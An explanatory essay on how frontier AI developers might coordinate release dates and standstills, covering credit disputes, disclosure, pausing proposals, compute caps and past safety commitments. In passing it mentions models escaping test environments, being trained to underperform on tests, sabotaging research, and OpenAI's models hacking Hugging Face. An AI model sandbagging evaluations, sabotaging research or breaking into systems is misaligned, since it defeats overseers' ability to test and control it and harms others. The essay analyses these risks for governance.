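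Arrangements for sharing credit also depend on someone who controls recognition. PLOS's editors can promise to ignore a rival's paper because they decide what PLOS publishes, but nobody can promise that AI customers will ignore a better product. The firms that test and rank models are the nearest equivalent to journal editors. They could publish on a single day the scores of all models finished in the same month, but this would probably affect news coverage more than sales.

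Developers could more easily provide dated proof of their work, as Darwin's letter did. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, and two years later he revealed the solution. A developer could do the same with a hash, a short string of characters computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. Publishing the hash of a finished model would prove that the model existed by that date while revealing nothing else about it. It would not prove that the model was good or that its developer had worked independently.

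A short window is useful only if copying takes longer than the window lasts. Biologists can rely on copying to take more than six months, but a dispute in mathematics in September 2026 suggested that for AI developers it might take less than a week.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million to anyone who settles whether their solutions can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model had found a blowup, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

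A few hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had posted blowup results for related equations. They had collaborated privately, using models from both companies. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* that they built on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Both they and OpenAI had studied fluids under a smooth outside force. In another post, Tao (2026) wrote that Alpöge and Buckmaster had to release their work "far earlier than planned due to external events". Scoop protection exists to prevent this kind of haste. Buckmaster apologised for the quality of the papers, which he had wanted to spend weeks rewriting.

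By Buckmaster's account, he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September, after hearing rumours about his work, to say that he and Alpöge would soon post results. The mathematician replied that details would help the two sides avoid competing. Three days later, OpenAI researchers told Buckmaster that their model had a proof and offered either to let him and Alpöge post their results a day before OpenAI did, or to have Buckmaster write up OpenAI's result himself. He declined both offers. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 025* that the second would have excluded Alpöge, whose job at Anthropic was an obstacle.

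The first offer was a coordinated announcement much like the one at the White House. But a scientist will agree to share credit only with someone who seems to have reached the result independently, and Buckmaster doubted that OpenAI had. He says the company eventually agreed that it had begun prompting its model after hearing of his progress. He had also put his drafts through OpenAI's coding tool, though he says he does not know whether the company used his data. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies having seen the unpublished work and says his prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

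Dates alone cannot resolve a disagreement like this one, because one side did its work in software that the other ran. A Lean check can't resolve it either. Torres quotes the mathematician Olga Holtz as saying that such a check "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit". An outside examiner with access to OpenAI's prompts and training records might have resolved it. The same kind of disagreement could arise among frontier developers whenever one company's engineers use another's models.

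Torres reports that OpenAI's agents needed only 88 hours. If a company can go from a rumour to a proof in four days, PLOS's six-month window would let it qualify as an independent discoverer of almost anything it heard about. A window of two or three days would exclude most such companies, but it would also exclude any honest rival who was a week behind.

Also, no independent body could settle the dispute in time. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) objects that OpenAI's paper names the company as its only author. Readers therefore can't tell who contributed what. The Clay Institute's rules require at least two years between publication and a prize, so the institute could not rule before late 2028. OpenAI's eligibility is also disputed. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett (2026) describes the outside force as a "controversial loophole"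 in the prize's terms.

Mathematicians can grant or refuse one another credit, but this gives them less influence over a company that wants to impress investors. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared that AI companies' use of mathematical problems as benchmarks was harming their subject. *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes their view that solving problems is only a means to understanding. A company may care much more about the solution, because that is the part it can advertise.

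On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof of blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations without any outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they had proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Tao notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both proofs relied heavily on AI. Each side now had a major result of its own, so the credit was easier to divide than it had seemed in September, though the two sides had not divided it by agreement.

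### Holding back dangerous findings

Computer security has a tradition of agreeing when to publish. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a product tells its maker privately and publishes the details once the maker has fixed it or a deadline has passed. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles such reports at Carnegie Mellon University, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero allows 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in that time, Project Zero waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. Without a deadline, the maker could leave the flaw unfixed and hope that nobody else found it.

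Rival companies have even released products on the same day under this system. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the domain name system, which computers use to turn web addresses into numerical ones. Microsoft, Cisco and other suppliers prepared fixes in secret for months and issued them together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate publicly about the details for a month, but the details leaked after 13 days. The suppliers had good reason to wait for one another, because attackers can study a fix to find the flaw and then exploit it in products not yet fixed. By contrast, a company usually gains by releasing an AI model before its rivals.

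The closest that frontier developers have come to this is a joint statement of 5 December 2026. In it, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. Both companies restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also moving their own systems to new cryptography by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had planned. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) calls the joint statement rare. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the companies and the government coordinated what they said that day, after a week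 of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

By withholding the dates, the companies also gave up any public claim to have been first. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two attacks, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a weakened form of the widely used AES cipher. Neither affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run an attack like the one on HAWK and see whether it recovers the keys. Nobody outside the small group with access can check the December findings this way.

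The December statement is good evidence that the two rivals can agree on what to announce and when, but weaker evidence that they could agree to delay a model. Each company gave up little by withholding the findings, because publishing a working attack on the internet's cryptography would have endangered its own systems and brought it much of the blame. Delaying a model would mean losing revenue. The companies also set no date for publishing their methods, although an organisation may need years to replace its cryptography, compared with the 90 days a software maker might need for a fix. They did not agree to stop looking for such attacks, and they endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

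### Releasing a model in stages

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version less than a tenth of that size because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two researchers at Brown University had already built and published a copy.

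Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software before attackers had a comparable model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put the model's ability to exploit flaws about seven months ahead of the trend, but found that its practical advantage in discovering them was unclear. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

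If Anthropic's rivals were close to the trend, it could wait two months and still be ahead. A developer with a two-week lead does not have that option and has the most to gain from a promise that its rivals will wait too. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. A developer gives up less this way than by holding back the whole model, so rivals might agree to it more readily.

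### A joint release rule

Suppose the frontier developers wanted to do together what Anthropic did alone. Their rule might contain four terms.

| Term | What a developer would do |
|---|---|
| Notice | Tell an outside evaluator when it finishes training a model above an agreed level of capability, and lodge a hash of the weights |
| Common tests | Give the evaluator access to run the same tests on every developer's model |
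| Waiting period | Wait at least 30 days after giving notice |
| Earliest date | Release only on the first day of a month, once the wait is over and the model has passed |

Developers have some experience testing each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes how, in 2025, OpenAI evaluated two of Anthropic's Claude models and Anthropic evaluated four of OpenAI's. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable in simulated abuse. Each company was willing to let a competitor look for faults in its models, but under a release rule a bad result would delay a product, so a rival should not grade the test.

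Suppose developer A gives notice on 3 March and developer B on 20 March. Their waiting periods end on 2 April and 19 April, and both can release on 1 May. A's 17-day lead gives it no extra time alone on the market, and it would gain nothing by finishing its tests in a week. Each developer also knows that the other cannot surprise it with an earlier release, provided both keep to the rule.

A third developer that gave notice on 3 April would miss the cutoff for the May release date by two days and have to wait until June. Fixed dates therefore create a new rush to finish training before the cutoff. Quarterly releases would put more rivals on the same date, but a developer that narrowly missed the cutoff would have to wait three more months instead of one. The 30-day notice period would at least keep developers from rushing the tests, since they could not make up for a late start by cutting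 the tests short.

The rule would still let the developers race on research, since each could use its finished model to build the next one during the waiting period. Requiring notice would make a secret lead harder to build up, but it would not remove a lead that the others knew about. The developers could also ban research use until the tests were over. This would slow development itself, much as scientists have occasionally slowed risky research with moratoria, but the ban would be much harder to check than a release date.

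How much the rule would help depends on why being first is an advantage. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma above, cheating yielded 10 points and restraint 6, and restraint could be sustained only with a discount factor of at least 0.50. Suppose 3 of the 4 points gained by cheating came from reaching customers and investors first, and a joint release date removed them. Cheating would then yield 7, and a discount factor of 0.20 would sustain a limit on training. If only 1 of the 4 points came from reaching the market first and the rest from a head start on the next model, the minimum would fall only to 0.43. As AI does more of the research, the head start accounts for more of the gain, so a shared release date would help less.

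## The terms of a standstill: what triggers it, what it covers and what ends it

A joint release date would leave developers free to race on research. To slow the research itself, they would have to agree on which activity to stop, when to stop it and what would let them restart. Few people who call for a slowdown have been that specific. Leicht points out in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that supporting the idea of pacing frontier AI development is easy, but defending any particular way of doing it is much harder.

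In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Favaro and Clark do not answer those three questions, and Scientific American described Anthropic as short on specifics. Developers would also need to settle what the standstill covers, how long it lasts and what happens to anyone who breaks it.

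### Pausing after a failed test

The most developed proposal is coordinated pausing, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published in 2023. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes how it would work:

1. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
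4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to contain it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds that the parties have defined.

Suppose testing shows that developer A's new model can break into a bank's network unaided. A stops work on it. B and C, which are training models of about the same capability, stop too, although neither of their models has failed a test. A therefore loses no ground to them by admitting what it found. But a failure still halts A's own work, so A has some reason to test less thoroughly. A developer that has fallen behind might even welcome a failure, because it would stop the leaders.

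The parties would also have to define a "similar" model. If they defined it by the computing power used in training, a developer with a more efficient method could keep building something equally dangerous. If they used test results, every developer would have to test its unfinished models regularly.

Alaga and Schuett describe several versions of the scheme. In the loosest, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and only public pressure enforces the pause. In a formal agreement, developers commit in advance to pausing under set conditions. Alternatively, each developer could sign a contract with the same auditor, who would test all their models and decide when they must pause. A government could also require the tests and pauses by law.

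Fudenberg and Koh point out that developers who can watch one another closely may each wait for the others to stop first. A shared auditor would help with this because it could tell all of them to stop at the same moment. Felstead thinks a standstill arranged this way is also easier to defend under antitrust law than a formal agreement, though still risky.

### What sets it off

Developers could also agree to stop on a fixed date, or after an incident such as a model escaping its test environment. Everyone can see when a date arrives, but it has no connection to the danger. An incident is hard to dismiss once it becomes public. However, the standstill would then start only after something has gone wrong, and developers would have a reason to keep quiet about an incident that would halt their work.

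A test threshold has to be well below the capability level that worries the parties. Favaro and Clark report that the length of tasks AI models can reliably complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, a developer that tested its models every three months could overshoot a threshold by nearly 70% before anyone noticed.

A company might also train its models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that auditors could catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks. AI systems could also search the company's research for signs of such training.

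Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman would prefer the first threshold for a standstill to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This tracks the danger more closely than a test score does, but two developers could argue for months about whether the threshold has been reached.

### Limiting computing power

The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and perhaps 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share for capability research directly. It estimates that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the runaway phase of recursive self-improvement by about a year. In its example, a company without a cap uses 64% for capability research.

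Auditors could check such a cap without judging how dangerous any model is, and the same rule would apply to every company. *On restraining AI development* adds that advanced AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives anyone enforcing a limit some leverage.

A company could evade the cap by having a customer generate training data and send it back, or by training on records of customer use. The AI Futures Project would forbid both. A company could also label capability research as safety research. To discourage this, the group would make companies publish the code and results of their safety work, so that any advance in capability would help rivals as much as the company that paid for it. Companies might respond by keeping their best methods out of the experiments they had to publish, which would make the safety research less useful.

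A percentage also doesn't limit the total, so a company that doubled its chips could double its research and still be under 15%. And a minimum for safety research might not slow anything by itself. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that if a company takes the extra computing power from serving customers, it reaches each level of capability on the same date as before. The added safety work still cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in Gan's main case, but developers who want a slowdown have to specify that the computing power must come out of capability research.

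### Limiting capability

A limit on capability would let companies keep improving their models as long as their safeguards kept up. Amodei's version would block the training or deployment of models that pass set thresholds without matching gains in safety and security, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose similar limits that would loosen as safety methods improve.

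In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post that proposes a movable limit, Downes (2026) calls the idea a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is unfair to movable limits in general, which could still be strict at any given time, but it is a reasonable reaction to a proposal that gives no starting figure.

This approach is attractive because it restrains companies only when their models are dangerous and rewards them for making models safer. If a company caught a model trying to sabotage its research, it could withdraw that model and fix the problem without slowing everything else. But it is hard to measure capability and judge safeguards.

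OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to compare their progress by perplexity. To calculate it, researchers record the probability p that a model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next in a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p).

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 10% would score 10, and one that gave it 20% would score 5, so lower is better. Scores are comparable only if developers use the same text and account for differences in how their models divide it into tokens. The text must also stay secret, because a model trained on it would get a misleadingly good score.

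Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objects that perplexity doesn't track a model's full range of abilities and that relying on it could push companies to concentrate on post-training, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026). A developer close to the limit could stop pretraining and still use post-training to teach the model to write better code or attack networks. Anthropic prefers to use several measures at once. That would be harder to game, but the parties would have to agree on how to weight them.

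Judging safeguards is harder still. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. Assessors would have to rely on loose judgement while companies pressed them to approve, so they might approve a dangerous model. Westover compares this kind of pacing to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, which works only if the brakes are as good as the driver thinks.

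The AI Futures Project, which considers a well-run version of this system the ideal, gives 1% a month as an example of the existential risk a government might allow each company to take. If three companies each took that risk independently for a year, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 30%. The group calls the figure "enormously high".

### Limiting the use of new models

Amodei's "speed limit" would initially make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build later ones, and an agency could lengthen that wait. The AI Futures Project has suggested nine months. In Anthropic's own 14-day version, according to Parekh, staff may still use the new model for safety and security work.

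A wait gives staff time to look for signs that a model would sabotage research or pass its own aims on to its successor, before it has the chance to do either. The public may also get to use a model before it starts speeding up its developer's research. Sceptics about recursive self-improvement should find the rule easy to accept, because if new models add little to research, a developer loses little by waiting to use them.

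Amodei's rule would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none significant by itself. Auditors would also have to decide whether an engineer who asks the new model to fix some code is doing capability research, safety research or ordinary maintenance. And a company could do forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026) writes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on research has this problem.

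In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, elifland and romeo judge caps on computing power to be about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect later. The combination also seems the most promising basis for a standstill, because both limits rely on things auditors can record, while a capability limit depends on judgements that rivals would have strong reasons to dispute.

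### How much time a wait buys

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, 14 days is about 12% of the doubling time, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends is 50% to 75%. On that trend, a company whose best model could handle 12-hour tasks would have one that could handle 13-hour tasks after 14 days, 17-hour tasks after 60 days and 20-hour tasks after 90.

Those figures show how much progress would be lost if all work stopped. A wait before using a model for research costs less, because staff carry on with the previous model and training runs already under way continue. Some of the wait may also overlap with testing that the company would have done anyway. If the old model lets researchers work at speed v and the new one at speed w, a wait of D days delays progress by

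D × (1 − v/w).

If the old model makes research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast, each wait delays research by a quarter of the wait's length.

| Waiting period | Share of a four-month doubling | Delay from one wait |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12% | 3.5 days |
| 60 days | 50% | 15 days |
| 90 days | 75% | 22.5 days |

The delays add up if the rule applies to every new model. After four generations, 60-day waits would have set research back by 60 days in total. The setback would be larger if new models were much better than the old ones. If each model tripled the speed of research, each 60-day wait would set it back by 40 days.

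Lifland (2026) uses a forecasting model to estimate these combined effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. If every small improvement had to wait 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. With a 14-day wait, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These are the middle values of very wide ranges.

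Amodei argued in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to work on alignment, which means making models reliably pursue the aims their developers intend. Lifland estimates that even the 90-day wait would fall well short of that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticizes the 14-day wait and supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models remain before a critical level. Six 14-day waits would then delay that level by at most 84 days, even if the company did no research during them.

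A delay can also put a company at a large competitive disadvantage while adding little safety. When Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by six weeks, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In Lifland's model, such a delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Developers who are going to accept a competitive disadvantage would do better to accept it for a limit that slows research.

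### Who decides, when work resumes and what a breach costs

As with release tests, a rival should not be the judge. The AI Futures Project would give several outside assessors the same access as employees and average their estimates of the risk, using the same weights for every company. Amodei would let a government agency block training and releases, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. OpenAI has also called for an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

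The more the adjudicator relies on judgement, the more its independence matters. A government could use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, while a uniform cap on computing power would give it much less room to do so. The adjudicator also needs a quick way to correct mistakes, because under coordinated pausing one false alarm stops several companies.

The parties also need to choose what happens if the adjudicator can't decide. If work restarts on a fixed date, a developer that dislikes the standstill can stall until then. If work restarts only after proof of safety, a stalemate could keep everyone stopped indefinitely, and fewer developers would sign. A fixed period that the adjudicator can renew if it gives reasons avoids both extremes.

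A restart could also bring a sudden jump in capability. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might prepare training data before a pause and use it afterwards, and that people would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. Developers could limit the jump by raising a cap on computing power in steps, for example from 5% to 10% and then 15%, with tests before each increase.

One possible penalty for a breach is to make the offender wait longer than everyone else. Suppose a developer gained 30 days of lead by using a model too early, and the others had an even chance of detecting the breach. To deter this, the penalty would have to take away more than 60 days of lead. In the example above, each day of waiting reduces the lead by only a quarter of a day, so the extra wait would have to exceed 240 days. A fine, or a temporary cut in the offender's research computing, would be more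 practical.

### Two moratoria that scientists kept

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other scientists warned him about it. By 1974 many laboratories could combine DNA from different species, and in July of that year Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They asked only for caution in experiments with other animal DNA.

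Nobody enforced the request. Berg later recalled that scientists everywhere had observed it, though some resented it. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, so researchers knew roughly when they would get a decision. About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, seven months after the letter. They replaced the moratorium with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and still ruled out a few of the most dangerous ones. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these rules into detailed guidelines for the research it funded.

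The H5N1 moratorium began in January 2012. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu might spread in people. Thirty-nine flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop work that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, and would stop experiments with strains that already did. They could still study how easily natural strains spread.

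They had planned to stop for 60 days, but governments and the World Health Organization needed longer to review the risks, and the moratorium lasted just over a year. No breaches are known. In January 2013, 40 researchers declared it over in countries whose authorities had settled the conditions for such work. They said that scientists in the United States, or with American funding, should wait for the US government's rules, which came the following month. Debate over whether the research was worth the risk continued, and in October 2014 the US government began a three-year pause in funding for a wider range of such experiments.

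Restraint was easier in both cases because the moratoriums covered a few experiments that specialists could describe precisely, while most work in their field continued. The two bird flu teams had already finished the studies that caused the alarm. The scientists also depended on public funders, who could cut off their money, and the people most exposed to an accident were the researchers and their colleagues. A frontier developer would be stopping its main line of work while its investors expected returns, and most of the danger would fall on other people.

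There was already some commercial interest in recombinant DNA by the time of Asilomar, since Stanford had applied for a patent on the methods in November 1974. But Genentech, the first company built around those methods, didn't open until 1976. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing to clone the insulin gene, which had obvious commercial value, and used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team said it had destroyed the resulting clones and repeated the work with approved material.

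The biologists also had little to gain from breaking either moratorium in secret, because they would have had to publish the forbidden experiment to get credit for it, and publication would have exposed the breach. A developer, by contrast, can secretly train a better model and use it to help develop the next one.

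## What developers have promised and what they have done

Frontier developers have never stopped work together as the biologists did. But they have signed many promises about safety, and in 2026 two of them paused parts of their own training. A company deciding whether to rely on a rival's signature would start from this record and give more weight to acts that required the rival to give something up. The table lists the kinds of acts from least to most demanding.

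| Kind of act | Has it happened? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of principle | Often | Commitments to the White House, 2023 |
| Sharing information | Yes | Frontier Model Forum agreement, 2025 |
| Testing each other's models | Yes | Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 |
| Unilateral pauses | Yes | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 |
| Binding mutual restraint | Never | None |

The joint statement on cryptography of 5 December 2026 comes closest to the last row, since Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted access to their findings. But as far as the public statement shows, either company could lift its restrictions without breaking a promise to the other.

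### Promises before 2026

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI has never announced that any rival qualifies. Because it decides for itself whether a rival's values are compatible and how close the rival is, others cannot rely on the promise when making their own plans.

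In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause and collected more than 30,000 signatures. No leading developer paused in response. Musk signed the letter in the same month he incorporated xAI. In April, Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was describing his company's existing plans, and he also criticised the letter.

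In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The companies promised to test models for security risks before release, share information about dangers, protect unreleased weights and report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. None of the commitments concerned the speed of development.

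The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 went further on paper. Sixteen signed at first, including xAI. Each promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Taken literally, this commits every signatory to pause unilaterally under some conditions. But each company sets its own level and judges whether its models have reached it, so two companies with equally dangerous models could come to opposite conclusions and both claim to have complied.

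The main rivals have also signed an agreement with one another, though it does not restrain them. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that all its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from people trying to exploit them, and worrying new capabilities. Amazon and Meta had joined the forum by then, but xAI had not. Sharing this information requires little of a company and helps it defend itself. Sharing it would also help in a standstill, because coordinated pausing works only if the other developers learn that a model has failed a test.

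Anthropic and OpenAI went a step further that summer by testing each other's models, but the cooperation was narrow. In August, shortly before the two companies published their results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken Anthropic's terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

### How well companies kept their promises

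*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

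These scores measure disclosure, which isn't quite the same as compliance. A company that guarded its weights well but didn't disclose how would score zero, and it might have good security reasons for its silence. But a rival would see the same public information as the researchers did, so an undisclosed safeguard would do little to build trust.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues compared the twelve safety policies that companies had published since the Seoul summit with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents kill people. The policies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall did not come from a lack of known methods.

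Individual cases fit this pattern. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a first, short safety report on it about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety policy and published one in August.

OpenAI made a promise more relevant to a standstill in July 2023, when it said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. In May 2024, just after OpenAI dissolved the team, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything near that share, citing people familiar with its work. Several proposed standstills would similarly restrict how a company divides its computing power, by capping the share it uses for capability research. Outsiders learned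 what had happened to OpenAI's promise only because insiders talked to a reporter.

Companies also assess themselves. Anthropic maintains a public page on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, where it notes that the frameworks overlap considerably. A company can therefore meet several commitments with the same work, so a long list of signatures can overstate how much it has agreed to do.

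### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a company policy, defines dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust those requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Anthropic had reserved a similar right in 2024.

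Such a clause is the reverse of a conditional commitment. Suppose xAI released a poorly safeguarded model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. OpenAI could then relax its own safeguards somewhat, and a third developer with a similar clause could point to both OpenAI and xAI. The least careful developer would gradually set the standard for everyone. OpenAI would have to announce any adjustment, which would at least give the others notice. It has not publicly invoked the clause.

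The best-known retreat came in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original policy, published in September 2023, committed Anthropic to stop training more capable models if it couldn't first put adequate safeguards in place. No other frontier developer had made as firm a promise to pause alone. Under the revised policy, as TIME described it, Anthropic promises a delay only if it both leads the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

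Jared Kaplan told reporters that stopping alone would help nobody. He also said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism. Anthropic repeated the argument in June. It said that one company could pause more easily than several, but would mostly hand the lead to whoever continued, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

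Futurism called the change a flagrant contradiction of Anthropic's reason for existing. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* quotes Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, as arguing that AI companies stalled regulation for years and so created the race that they now say leaves them no choice. He said the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

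The prisoner's dilemma supports Kaplan on the narrow question, because when one developer promises to hold back whatever the others do, the others still do best by racing. Replacing that promise with a conditional one could even help, if rivals could tell what would satisfy the condition. The new policy doesn't make this very clear, because rivals can't observe how large Anthropic thinks the risk is and may disagree with it about who is ahead. Tegmark's complaint is about the whole industry, and it applies less to Anthropic, which has supported some regulation, than to companies that lobbied to prevent it.

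Whatever the merits of the new policy, the revision made promises like the old one less credible. The old policy was meant for a time when models became dangerous and stopping became expensive. Anthropic dropped the promise as that time approached, without needing anyone else's consent. If Anthropic offered a rival a similar promise today, the rival would want to know what Anthropic would lose by revising it again.

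### The July letter and the summer's pauses

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Its signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Both companies endorsed it within hours. The signatories asked the US government to help build a way of slowing frontier development if that became necessary, so executives could sign without committing to slow development themselves.

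OpenAI had already begun to restrict its own research. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running frontier models on its research computers in any job that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It reviewed each job before letting it resume. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might have what it calls critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes a source as saying that the incident had started a broader change in how the laboratories thought about scaling safely.

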